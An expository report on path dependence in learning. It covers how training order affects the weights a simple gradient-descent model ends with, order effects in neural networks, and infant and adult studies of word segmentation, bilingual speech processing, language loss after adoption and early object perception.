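# Path dependence in concept learning, and whether capable learners converge on the same concepts

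## What it means for learning to depend on its order

Learning is path dependent when its end state depends on the route the learner took, and not only on the total evidence the learner received. Economists use the same term for markets and institutions. Puffert's *Path dependence* describes how choices people make under temporary conditions can outlast those conditions, so that present circumstances alone do not explain the result. In psychology and machine learning, the idea applies to how learners build new concepts out of ones they already have. This raises the question of whether two learners with the same evidence will end with the same concepts.

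Children learn to count in stages. Carey (2004) reports in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* that young two-year-olds can already recite "one, two, three, four, five", but take about another year and a half to work out what the words mean. They learn "one" first. A child at this stage who is asked for five pennies hands over a bunch no bigger than when asked for two. Six to nine months later the child learns "two", some months after that "three", and then, fairly suddenly, that each word in the list means one more than the word before.

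In psychology, bootstrapping means using concepts already learned as parts or cues for learning further ones. In Carey's strong version, the learner becomes able to express something it could not express at the start. For example, infants have a rough sense of quantity and can keep track of up to three separate objects, but neither ability lets them think of exactly fifteen. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) model a weaker version in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, in which the learner stores a useful combination of ideas and reuses it as a single piece. This learner could express everything it learns from the beginning, but with limited time it would never have found the longer combinations without the stored piece.

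Children who speak different languages take somewhat different routes to the same integer concepts, so bootstrapping does not by itself produce path dependence. Chinese and Japanese do not mark singular and plural on nouns, and Carey reports that children who speak them learn the meaning of "one" several months later than English-speaking children do. Russian has a plural system that treats two, three and four differently from five and up, and Russian children draw that distinction among number words before they can count properly.

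An order effect is a difference in outcome between learners given the same examples in different orders. It may be large on the day of the test and gone a week later. Lock-in occurs when a structure learned early persists even though later evidence would favour or permit another. Economists' favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed because typists had trained on it and textbooks taught it.

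### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network does. In a method called gradient descent, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

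A network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are usually random. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so that a second training run with the same seed can repeat them. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a learner produces for an input, such as the outputs of one layer's units when the network receives a photograph of a dog.

Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that, in gradient descent, the size and direction of each weight's next step depend on the current values of all the weights. Order can matter because earlier examples have changed those values, so the same example can push a network in different directions depending on what came before it.

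### Three lessons in two orders

The effect already appears in a model with two weights and no layers. Let the model predict w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs, and let it start with both weights at zero. The true rule is (1, −1), meaning w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. The model gets three lessons:

- Lesson A is the input (1, 0) with target 1.
- Lesson B is the input (1, 1) with target 0.
- Lesson C is the input (0, 1) with target −1.

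The true rule fits all three. The model learns each lesson by gradient descent until it fits perfectly, then moves on and never returns.

Many pairs of weights fit any single lesson, and gradient descent stops at the pair nearest to where it began. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* In the order A, B, C, lesson A requires w1 = 1 and leaves w2 at 0, which gives (1, 0). The model now predicts 1 for lesson B, where the target is 0. The nearest weights that sum to zero are (0.5, −0.5), so learning B undoes half of what lesson A taught. Lesson C then sets w2 to −1.

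In the order B, A, C, the starting weights already predict 0 for lesson B, so they don't change. Lesson A then changes them to (1, 0), and lesson C changes them to (1, −1), which is the true rule.

| Order | After first lesson | After second lesson | After third lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) |
| B, A, C | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

Both learners fit lesson C perfectly, but on lesson A one predicts 0.5 and the other predicts 1. Of the six orders, four reach the true rule, and the two with B in the middle fail. The inputs of A and C are at right angles, so learning one does not disturb the other, while B's input is at 45 degrees to both. Evron and colleagues prove that a learner taught two lessons once each forgets nothing if the lessons overlap completely or are at right angles, but does forget at angles in between. By their formula, forgetting is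 greatest at 45 degrees.

If both learners then continue training on all three lessons mixed together, they both converge to (1, −1). This is the only pair of weights that fits every lesson, and the error surface is bowl-shaped with its lowest point there. The order of the earlier lessons no longer affects the learners' weights. The learner that ended at (0.5, −1) needs only one more visit to lesson A to reach (1, −1).

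But if the further training consists of lesson B alone, the first learner moves from (0.5, −1) to (0.75, −0.75) and the second stays at (1, −1). Both now fit B perfectly, so the error is zero and the weights stop moving. This is a small example of lock-in, because the later evidence is consistent with the true rule but the first learner never reaches it. In this model, whether the history survives depends on whether the later evidence fits more than one answer, not on the amount of later training.

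The general picture is well understood for linear models like this one. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of lessons, each seen once, after which the learner has forgotten almost everything. They also prove that when some rule fits all the lessons, repeating them in a fixed cycle or at random shrinks forgetting towards zero. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) extends this result to random orders in which no lesson repeats, provided the number of lessons keeps growing. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because their error surfaces have many low points instead of one.

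### Order and the other things that make learners differ

Two learners can end up different for reasons other than order, most obviously because they saw different evidence. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, do not represent large exact numbers, according to research that Carey cites. Their language has no count list, so reordering a child's experiences would not change this.

In practice, the effect of order is easy to confuse with the effect of the examples themselves. Stein and Raidl describe an early experiment by Bengio and co-workers on curricula, which are deliberate orderings of training examples, usually from easy to hard. The network learned to sort regular shapes such as squares and circles before it was trained on more varied rectangles and ellipses, and its accuracy on new images depended on when the switch came. But moving the switch also changes how much the network trains on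 each kind of image, so a test of order alone has to keep the examples and their number fixed.

Even small differences in starting weights can change what a network learns. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, a slight change to a single weight was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later was not. Networks that had already trained on another task were much harder to divert, although more of this prior training made some language models less stable.

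If altering one weight can make two runs diverge, almost any reshuffling of the early examples should do so too, and finding that different orders produce different networks is close to trivial. A difference in the same direction for every seed would be more interesting. To detect one, an experimenter has to train on both orders from the same initial weights and repeat the comparison over many seeds.

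In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, and varied only the order of the examples. Networks trained with two fixed orderings reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems, after 487 and 659 passes through the data. A network trained on the same data in random order reached 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The successful networks represented numbers with waves whose base frequency matched the structure of the ordering, and this frequency was the same for every random seed LeDoux tried. Training stopped at 5,000 passes, so the experiment does not show whether the shuffled network would eventually have caught up.

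Chance can also produce differences that look like effects of order. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, uses an urn that starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of maroon balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between none and all, and the early draws strongly influence where. Yet the order of the draws is irrelevant. Three maroon draws and one brown draw leave the same urn in any order, and each order is equally likely. Two such urns end far apart because, by chance, different balls were drawn from them. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events matters, and coins "phat dependence" for those in which only the set of events matters.

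Others use the term more broadly. For instance, the 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses it to cover sensitivity to any detail of the training process, including random seeds. The narrower meaning suits this report's question, which is about learners with the same evidence.

### Effects that last and effects that fade

Page also distinguishes between history that affects each step and history that affects the long-run outcome. If the urn's rule is changed so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw depends on the draws before it, but the urn still always tends to half and half. An order effect measured halfway through training could likewise fade with further training. Strictly, only a difference in where learning ends up is path dependence, but experiments can only test whether a difference lasts through a finite amount of further training.

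In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) sort the traces of past training by how long they last. Many training programs keep a running average of recent weight changes, called momentum. The influence of any one step on this average halves about every seven steps at a decay setting of 0.9, and about every 700 at 0.999. The arrangement of the examples leaves traces that last on the scale of whole passes through the data. A network's weights at the end of one phase of training can shape the next phase for many thousands of steps. The most persistent trace is the position the weights have reached, which isn't held in a separate store that a researcher could clear. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis link this last kind to error surfaces with many low points, where doing update A and then B can lead to different weights than doing B and then A. The example of the three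 lessons shows that order can matter even on a surface with a single low point, if the lessons come one at a time.

Order effects depend on the learner as much as on the schedule. An ideal Bayesian reasoner scores every hypothesis by how well it predicts each observation and multiplies the scores. It typically reaches the same conclusion whatever the order of the observations, because the order of multiplication does not change the product. Real learners cannot track every hypothesis. In *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, Abbott and Griffiths (2011) simulated learners that track a limited set. Half of the evidence suggested that eating a plant causes an allergic reaction and half that it prevents one, so the two halves cancelled out.

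A simulated learner that never discarded a candidate concluded, correctly, that there was no effect. When the learner replaced poor candidates after every observation, it kept the conclusion supported by the first half of the evidence, because it had already discarded the candidates that the later, contrary evidence would have supported. A third version replaced candidates only occasionally and generated new variations when it did; its conclusions followed the most recent evidence. So the same observations in the same order can produce no order effect, a bias towards early evidence (a primacy effect) or one towards late evidence (a recency effect), depending on what the learner discards and whether it can recover it.

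### Four things that might converge

To say that two learners converge is to say little until one adds in what respect. At least four answers are in use.

Behaviour is the easiest to check. Two systems match in behaviour if they reach nearly the same accuracy on the same test. The two learners in the example match perfectly on lesson C and disagree on lesson A, so how much a match tells us depends on the test. Systems can also match in behaviour long before their weights have settled. Suppose a learner in the setting that Evron and colleagues analyse alternates fifty times between two lessons only one degree apart. By their formulas, the squared distance between the learner's weights and the joint solution can still be 97% of its starting value, while the average squared error on the lessons is below 0.0002.

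The geometry of representations concerns which inputs a system treats as alike. One network may treat a wolf as similar to a husky, while another treats it as closer to a bear. A representational similarity score measures how far two systems agree about this. The usual score for networks, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pairwise similarities among inputs in one network with those in the other. It ignores how the units are numbered, which is useful because shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Kwok and colleagues note that such scores can detect differences between networks whose performance is identical. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) applies CKA to pairs of networks with reversed training histories for this reason.

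Learners can also differ in the features they pick out and the algorithm they run on them. One pupil decides whether 3,478 is even by looking at the last digit, another by halving the whole number. They give the same answers but would go wrong in different ways. A similarity score may miss this difference, and finding it generally requires studying the computation directly.

The last sense of convergence concerns the concepts a learner can express. The young children Carey describes can recite "five" before they can mean five by it. Two learners converge in this sense only if each can state, or at least act on, the distinctions the other draws, however differently they store them. This sense is the closest to the opening question and the hardest to measure, and most experiments on networks address one of the other three.

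Whether learning depends on its order matters partly because of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Its supporters look mainly at geometry, testing whether separately trained networks come to agree on which inputs are near one another.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favours certain abstractions, which a wide range of learners will come to use. An abstraction is a summary that drops detail and keeps what is useful for prediction across many situations, as "temperature" does for the motions of countless molecules. The hypothesis is about concepts, so two learners could satisfy it even if their internal geometry differed considerably. Under either hypothesis, learners may take different routes, as long as the differences that matter disappear during learning.

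## How infants' first words shape the way they find later ones

Speech has no dependable gaps between words. A speaker runs "pretty" and "baby" together, and no single sound marks word boundaries in every language. Adults find the boundaries mainly by recognising the words. Infants know few words or none, so they must first work out where one stops and the next starts. Dividing continuous input into units, such as words in speech or objects in vision, is called segmentation.

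Many developmental psychologists think that infants find words in speech by bootstrapping. Infants learn from the first few words they find what words in their language usually sound like, and they use this knowledge to find more. If that is right, early learning changes how infants hear later speech, which raises the question of whether different first words would have a lasting effect.

### Finding words from syllable statistics

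Syllables in the same word repeatedly occur together. Transitional probability measures how likely one syllable is to be followed by another. It is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first syllable occurs with anything after it.

Suppose a language has only three words, *nalo*, *fike* and *dumi*, and an infant hears this:

nalofikenalodumifikeduminalo

| Syllable | What comes next | Transitional probability |
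|---|---|---|
| na | lo, lo, lo | 1 |
| lo | fi, du | 1/2 for each |
| fi | ke, ke | 1 |
| ke | na, du | 1/2 for each |
| du | mi, mi | 1 |
| mi | fi, na | 1/2 for each |

In an artificial language of three words, the next syllable is certain within a word but uncertain at the end of one. A learner who places a boundary wherever the probability drops can find all three words without hearing pauses or knowing what the words mean. Real speech is harder to divide this way because some pairs of words often occur together and one-syllable words have no internal transitions to measure.

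Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether babies can do something like this. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented three-syllable words in random order. The speech contained 180 words, spoken in a monotone without pauses or stress. The transitional probability between adjacent syllables was 1 within words and about a third across word boundaries. Each infant then heard three-syllable strings one at a time, each repeated for as long as the infant kept looking towards a blinking light. If infants look longer during one type of string than another, they can tell the two types apart.

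The infants listened for 7.97 seconds on average to words from the stream and for 8.85 seconds to strings that put the same syllables in an unfamiliar order. A second group of 24 infants heard a harder comparison between words and "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. They had heard the part-words before too, but only where one word followed another. They listened for 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words. Saffran and her co-workers interpreted the longer listening times as interest in something less familiar.

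The second result could simply reflect how often the infants had heard each string, because each word occurred about 45 times in the stream and any given part-word only about 15. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, controlled for frequency by making some words more common than others. A part-word that spans two common words can then occur as often as a rare word, although its transitional probability is lower. Eight-month-olds still distinguished the rare words from these part-words.

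It is less clear how much this ability helps infants at home. In a 2010 experiment by Johnson and Tyler, eight-month-olds failed to segment an artificial language when its words varied in length, as they do in every real language. In *When Mommy Comes to the Rescue of Statistics* (Mersad and Nazzi, 2012), infants succeeded with this kind of stream when it included a word they already knew, the French *maman*. A familiar word shows where the word before it ends and where the word after it starts. So syllable statistics may be weak on their own but still useful to an infant who knows a word or two.

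### From a few words to a stress rule

Most English content words begin with a stressed syllable, which is longer, louder and higher in pitch than its neighbours. An infant can't learn this just by noticing that stressed and unstressed syllables alternate, because the same alternation would occur if stress marked the ends of words. The infant has to pick out some words first to learn where the stress falls in them.

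*Discovering Words in Fluent Speech* (Thiessen and Erickson, 2013) describes how infants could find their first words through syllable statistics. The infant picks out a few clusters of syllables that reliably occur together, such as "baby", "diaper" and "shoe". Memory then combines these examples, strengthening what they share and cancelling out their differences. The three words have no consonant or vowel in common, but all start with a stressed syllable, so the infant begins to treat any stressed syllable as the probable start of a word. This is much quicker than counting how often syllables occur together, since a stressed syllable suggests a boundary the first time the infant hears it.

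The rule that words begin with a stressed syllable also causes mistakes. *The Beginnings of Word Segmentation in English-Learning Infants* (Jusczyk, Houston and Newsome, 1999) reports 15 experiments on how infants find two-syllable words in fluent speech. At seven and a half months, infants could pick out words stressed on the first syllable. But when they heard passages in which "is" often followed "guitar", they picked out "taris", which joins the stressed syllable of "guitar" to "is".

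To find out which cue infants favor, experimenters build speech in which stress and syllable statistics suggest different word boundaries. Johnson and Jusczyk (2001) did this with a stream of three-syllable words like the 1996 one, and their eight-month-olds followed the stress. Thiessen and Saffran (2003), in *When Cues Collide*, repeated the comparison at two ages. They built a stream from four two-syllable words (*dapu*, *dobi*, *bugo* and *diti*) and stressed the first syllable of every word in one version and the second in the other. Nine-month-olds followed stress and ignored the statistics, so they picked out different units from the two versions. Seven-month-olds relied more on the statistics and picked out the same units from both.

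The bootstrapping account predicts this change between seven and nine months, but the evidence so far is only a correlation with age. To test for a causal link, Thiessen and Saffran (2007), in *Learning to Learn*, tried to produce the change in the laboratory. They first played infants a list of 30 invented words twice, with a pause after each word so the boundaries were obvious. The list took about two minutes. In the key conditions, every word had its stress on the second syllable, against the English pattern. The infants then heard one of the two continuous streams and took a listening test in which the stress was neutral.

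Thiessen and Erickson later used much the same materials with five-month-olds. One condition used a list with first-syllable stress, and another used no list. The table shows average listening times from both studies. The last column gives the researchers' interpretation, which assumes that infants listen longer to strings they have not already picked out.

| Age | Stress in the list | Stress in the stream | Words (seconds) | Part-words (seconds) | Units the infants picked out |
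|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | no list | first syllable | 6.9 | 8.3 | words |
| 5 months | no list | second syllable | 7.2 | 8.4 | words |
| 5 months | first syllable | first syllable | 5.9 | 7.0 | words |
| 5 months | first syllable | second syllable | 7.6 | 6.7 | part-words |
| 7 months | second syllable | second syllable | 6.4 | 8.1 | words |
| 7 months | second syllable | first syllable | 7.9 | 6.2 | part-words |
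| 9 months | first syllable | first syllable | 6.4 | 7.5 | words |
| 9 months | first syllable | second syllable | 6.6 | 5.8 | part-words |
| 9 months | second syllable | second syllable | 5.6 | 6.6 | words |

The nine-month-olds had already learned the English rule that words start with a stressed syllable, so they divided the stream in the wrong places when its words had second-syllable stress. Hearing two minutes of examples with second-syllable stress corrected this. A list in which only 24 of the 30 words had that stress also worked, which matters because real languages have exceptions. On this evidence alone, though, the infants might just have stopped relying on stress and gone back to syllable statistics, which would also have led them to the right words.

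The seven-month-olds' results rule that out for their age. They would normally have used the statistics and got both streams right. After hearing the list, they got the stream with first-syllable stress wrong, as would a learner who thinks stress marks the second syllable of a word. So they had learned a new rule from the list, and it overrode a cue that had worked for them.

### Which cue comes first

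According to the bootstrapping account, infants use syllable statistics before stress, but several researchers doubt this. Höhle and co-workers found that German-learning infants know the typical stress pattern of German words by six months. They argued that infants this young could not yet have found words through statistics, so the stress pattern must have come from somewhere else. Infants might learn it from words that adults say in isolation. Nazzi and others have proposed that infants are sensitive to their language's rhythm very early and start segmenting speech by its rhythmic unit, such as the stressed syllable in English or German.

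Thiessen and Erickson replied by testing five-month-olds. These infants segmented a speech stream with no stress, and they followed the syllable statistics when stress and statistics disagreed. If infants can use syllable statistics at five months, they have time to pick up some words and notice the stress pattern by six months. This shows that the account is possible, but not that the German infants learned the stress pattern this way.

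In *Prosody outweighs statistics in 6‐month‐old German‐learning infants' speech segmentation*, Marimon, Langus and Höhle put stress and transitional probabilities in conflict for German-learning infants. At six months the infants relied more on stress, and when the researchers removed the stress, they found no sign that the infants had segmented the speech stream. This is hard to reconcile with the results for English-learning infants, who seem to use statistical cues at five and seven months and prefer stress by eight or nine.

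The order of the stages may differ between English and German. If so, learners can reach much the same result by different routes, since adult speakers of both languages use stress to find words. But these results come from different laboratories, which used different recordings and procedures, and the effects are small enough for such details to matter.

### How much weight the infant experiments can bear

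A common measure of effect size is the average difference in listening time divided by how much that difference varies from infant to infant. The published statistics imply values of about 0.47 and 0.49 for the two experiments of 1996. With 24 infants, the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 0.42, so both results passed it narrowly. Thiessen and Erickson tested only 10 infants per condition, a number they based on the effects in the 2003 study. With 10 infants the threshold is about 0.72, and they report values of about 0.8 to 1.0 for single groups. A sample that small can yield a significant result only if the measured effect is large, whatever its true size. The evidence is therefore weakest for the youngest infants, who are central to the dispute.

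A longer look is also hard to interpret. Thiessen's interpretation requires infants to prefer novelty throughout, but in *At 11 months, prosody still outranks statistics* (Johnson and Seidl, 2009), infants who heard an artificial language with only statistical cues preferred the familiar items. Bergmann and Cristia (2016) pooled 168 experiments with 3,774 infants on segmenting words from the native language, and found a preference for familiar items at every age. Those experiments mostly used natural speech, so the finding may not apply to synthetic streams. But it does mean that a single listening time is not enough to determine which units an infant has picked out.

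The comparisons between conditions are safer. Seven-month-olds who had heard the same list preferred part-words after one stream and words after the other. The streams differed only in where the stress fell, so stress must have affected the infants, however one interprets each preference. Thiessen and Saffran also consider whether a harder stream flips the preference from novelty to familiarity. They ran the condition in the second-to-last row of the table largely to exclude this explanation, and the results make it less likely but don't rule it out.

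### Changing cues is not lock-in

Infants who move from syllable statistics to stress have changed how they find words, probably because of the words they already knew. This is bootstrapping, but it isn't yet path dependence, because the infants reached the rule that their total evidence supports. All the infants in these experiments were learning English, in which stress is a good guide to where words start. The rule infants reach depends on their language. French-learning infants in Canada, whose language does not usually stress the first syllable, don't treat stress as the start of a word at eight months.

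The rule's worst error starts to fade by 11 months, when English-learning infants begin to pick out words like "guitar". Johnson and Seidl, using the methods of Johnson and Jusczyk, found that infants of that age still relied on stress over statistics, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come from trusting stress less. Thiessen and Saffran suggest that older infants get such words right by combining more cues. On that view, infants keep the early rule and learn other cues that correct its mistakes. An early structure can thus persist for months and do little harm to what the infant can learn.

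To show lock-in, an experimenter would have to give two groups of infants the same words in different orders, continue until both had plenty of evidence for the better rule, and check whether one group still used the worse one. None of these studies does that. The 2007 experiments come closest, and their results are evidence against lock-in, because about two minutes of new examples counteracted a preference that months of English had built up. However, the infants were tested immediately, so the old preference may have returned later that day.

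### Two languages in succession

Researchers have compared orders more directly in adults, who can sit through longer experiments. Gebhart, Aslin and Newport (2009) played adults about five and a half minutes of one artificial language and then the same amount of another, in the same voice and with no break. The languages shared half their syllables, but in different arrangements. The adults learned the first language but scored no better than chance on the second.

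They could learn the second language, though, if they were told in advance that there would be two languages and heard a 30-second pause between them, or if the second language was three times as long. Gebhart and co-workers suggested that people assume a source of sound stays the same unless something signals a change, so they treat the new syllable patterns as noise in the old language.

Zinszer and Weiss (2013), in *When to Hold and When to Fold*, repeated the experiment with the same two languages and then varied the schedule. Each version had 15 to 20 participants, who were tested by choosing between a word and a part-word, so chance was 50%.

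| Schedule (minutes and seconds) | Total, first language | Total, second language | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5:30, second 5:30 | 5:30 | 5:30 | 75% | 58% |
| First 2:45, second 2:45, then both again | 5:30 | 5:30 | 67% | 60% |
| First 5:30, second 2:45, first 2:45, second 2:45 | 8:15 | 5:30 | 70% | 69% |
| First 5:30, second 2:45, first 2:45 | 8:15 | 2:45 | 73% | 55% |
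| First 5:30, second 5:30, first 2:45 | 8:15 | 5:30 | 60% | 63% |

The first two schedules contain the same amounts of the same languages, so a difference in their results is an order effect. With one switch, students scored 17 percentage points higher on the first language than on the second. With three switches, the gap was 7 points and no longer statistically significant. Zinszer and Weiss describe this as eliminating the first language's advantage, but most of the change came from students doing worse on the first language. Their score on the second rose by only two points.

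The third schedule provides better evidence. The students heard the first language for a full five and a half minutes before anything changed, and they still scored 69% on the second. If a long first block had fixed the first language's patterns in place, they should have scored lower. Zinszer and Weiss conclude that repeated switching helps people notice that there are two languages. The last schedule has the same totals as the third but one fewer switch, and its scores are lower for both languages.

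Bulgarelli and Weiss (2016), in *Anchors Aweigh*, found another way to help people learn a second language after the first. They tested students after every minute or so of listening and counted a language as mastered at seven correct answers out of eight. When everyone heard five blocks of each language, 52 of 69 students mastered the first, usually within two blocks, but only 20 of those 52 (38%) mastered the second. In the next experiment, students moved to the second language as soon as they had mastered the first, and 33 of 47 (70%) mastered both.

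So the extra listening after people had learned the first language interfered with learning the second. Bulgarelli and Weiss speculate that people pay less attention once they feel they know what is coming. Adding a change of voice, a warning about the two languages, or both with a pause did not raise the share further; it stayed between 52% and 62%. This fits the idea that an early switch and an explicit cue help in the same way, by making the change easier to notice.

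The students who mastered both languages learned the second without losing the first. On a final test of 16 questions, where guessing would give 8, they averaged 9.6 on the first language and 11.4 on the second. The first language had the advantage earlier, but by this test the students remembered the second slightly better.

These order effects are real and large, but calling them lock-in would be an overstatement, because the second language became learnable with more exposure, a hint, more switching or an earlier switch. In the earlier toy model's terms, later evidence was enough to move the learner, provided the learner took it as evidence about something new. The experiments also last less than half an hour, whereas a first language has years to become established.

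*The curse of knowledge* concerns adults with that kind of history. Every language restricts which sounds can begin a word. No English word, for example, begins with the sounds "km". *The curse of knowledge* reports that when such restrictions in adults' first language conflict with the syllable statistics of an artificial one, the adults have trouble using the statistics. Their earlier knowledge is hard to set aside even though the new evidence is perfectly consistent. The exposure was again brief, and immigrants do learn to hear words that break the rules of their first language, so the result is better evidence of slow learning than of a permanent limit.

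### One rhythm or two

People who grow up with two languages provide a different test. French listeners tend to divide speech into syllables. They are quicker to detect "ba" in *balance*, where it is the whole first syllable, than in *balcon*, where the first syllable is "bal", and they are quicker to detect "bal" in *balcon* than in *balance*. English listeners don't show this pattern and divide speech at stressed syllables instead. If an infant who hears both languages can use both methods, a bilingual adult might be expected to have both.

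In *The monolingual nature of speech segmentation by bilinguals*, Cutler, Mehler and colleagues (1992) tested fluent French-English bilinguals. As a group, they did not behave like French speakers in French and English speakers in English. The researchers then divided them by which language they would keep if they had to lose one. Those who chose French used syllables to segment French but did not use stress to segment English. Those who chose English used stress in English and did not use syllables in either language. Cutler and colleagues concluded that a person can acquire only one of these rhythmic procedures.

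If so, this lock-in is more serious than any in the artificial-language experiments. These people had heard an enormous amount of both languages, yet each still seemed to lack a segmentation procedure that monolingual speakers of one of them would have. They nevertheless understood both fluently, so they must have been finding the words in that language by some other means, perhaps just by recognising them.

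The French-dominant bilinguals did not divide English speech into syllables, either. They had learned to stop using this procedure where it would not help, so their early habit did not determine everything that came after it.

The experiment can suggest that the two procedures exclude each other, but it cannot show whether the order in which people learn their languages decides which procedure they get. The researchers sorted people by the language they preferred as adults, and that preference might reflect which language came first, which one they had heard more, or where they were living. The tests are also disputed, since Content and co-workers (2001) largely failed to find the syllable effect in French speakers who listened to invented words. If the effect is unreliable even in monolinguals, its absence in some bilinguals is less informative.

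Bilingual infants look more flexible than these adults. Gervain and Werker (2013) studied seven-month-olds who were learning English and a language, such as Japanese, that puts the verb after its object. English marks phrases mostly by lengthening a syllable, while the other languages raise its pitch or loudness. The infants used whichever cue they heard to decide how to divide up an artificial language. So a seven-month-old can hold two rhythmic patterns and select the right one. This experiment was about phrases and word order, whereas Cutler's was about syllables and stress within words. The result makes it less plausible that infants are limited to one rhythm from birth, but they may still settle on one procedure later.

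### What remains of a language after it stops

International adoption is the closest thing to an ideal experiment on whether early speech learning is hard to undo. A child hears one language for months or years, then moves to a family that speaks another and never hears the first again. If the early learning is hard to undo, the child should retain something of the first language.

Pallier and co-workers (2003) tested eight adults who had been born in Korea and adopted into French-speaking families between the ages of three and eight. Most of them would have spoken Korean well by the time they were adopted. As adults, they could not tell Korean sentences from sentences in other languages they did not know, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean. The researchers concluded that a second language can replace the first.

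Pierce and co-workers (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scanned girls aged 9 to 17 who were born in China and adopted into French-speaking families at about one year old, on average. The girls no longer spoke or understood any Chinese. In Chinese, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, can change which word it is. When the girls listened for differences in tone, an area on the left side of the brain responded as it did in girls who still spoke Chinese. This response was absent in girls who had only ever known French.

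Pierce's adoptees had heard their birth language for much less time than Pallier's had, so longer exposure doesn't explain why Pierce found a trace of it and Pallier didn't. The difference in tests probably matters more. Pallier's main tests used whole sentences and words, which someone could easily forget while staying sensitive to certain sounds. Tone is also a simple feature that infants hear constantly. And with only eight adoptees, Pallier's study could have missed a modest difference in brain activity. The two results are compatible if adoptees lose the vocabulary of their birth language but keep some of its sound system.

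Relearning experiments suggest that people who heard a language early in life have a head start in learning it again. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) trained Dutch-speaking adults, some of them adopted from Korea as children, to hear and pronounce Korean consonants that Dutch speakers find difficult. The adoptees improved more than the others, and those adopted before six months old did as well as those adopted after 17 months. An ordinary test before the training would have shown little of this advantage.

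A second study by Pierce and co-workers, in 2015, tested whether the first language affects the next one. Children adopted from China who now spoke only French took a memory test with French-sounding invented words. They did as well as children who had always spoken only French, but their brain activity looked more like that of children who spoke both Chinese and French, with extra activity in regions that help control attention. The two groups reached the same scores somewhat differently, years after the adoptees had stopped hearing Chinese. However, the adoptees had also started French later than children who had always spoken it, and the scans cannot separate the effect of learning Chinese first from that of learning French late.

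## Blurred and colourless early vision in children and in neural networks

Vision poses much the same problem as speech, because nothing in the light that reaches the eye marks where one object stops and the next begins. Objects also often hide parts of one another. Adults see a dog behind a picket fence as one animal, even though only separate strips of it are visible.

### Motion works before shape and colour

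Adults work out which visible parts belong together from cues such as shared colour, alignment and common motion. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested which of these cues four-month-olds use. They showed each infant a rod with a block hiding its middle, and repeated this until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. Then they took the block away and showed either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap where the block had been. Infants who had perceived a single rod behind the block should find the two short rods new and look at them longer.

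The table shows how many seconds longer the infants looked at each test object than they had at the end of the first display. Each row is a different group of 16 infants.

| First display | Complete object | Object with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Block moves in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
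| Two mismatched parts move together behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

Infants treated the rod as one object only when it moved behind the block. When nothing moved, they had no preference, although the two ends had the same colour and lined up exactly. In the last row, the parts were a black rod and a speckled red polygon that did not line up, but infants still treated them as one object when they moved together.

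The speech experiments had to assume that infants prefer novelty, but Kellman and Spelke were able to test this. They showed other infants a complete or a broken rod, fully visible in front of the block, and these infants later looked longer at the rod they had not seen.

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century argued that people see the simplest, most regular arrangement without learning to. These results are hard to reconcile with that view. Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants instead start with an unlearned idea of an object as something connected that moves as a unit. But four-month-olds have already watched things move for four months, so they could have learned the motion cue. Infants take much longer to start using the other cues. Spelke and co-workers found in 1993 that even nine-month-olds were only weakly sensitive to alignment and similarity.

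The brain could use motion to learn the later cues. Pawan Sinha's vision laboratory at MIT proposes that it first groups regions that move together, then learns that such regions also tend to share a colour or orientation. It could then use colour and orientation to group regions when nothing is moving (MIT News, 2009). This would be bootstrapping, as in the account of how infants learn to use stress.

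### Learning to see late

In infants, visual experience and brain growth happen together, so it is hard to tell which of them produces a new ability. Studying people who gain sight late is one way to separate the two. In 2005 Sinha started Project Prakash, which finds children in India with curable blindness, treats them and studies how they learn to see. Many have cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project had by then screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400.

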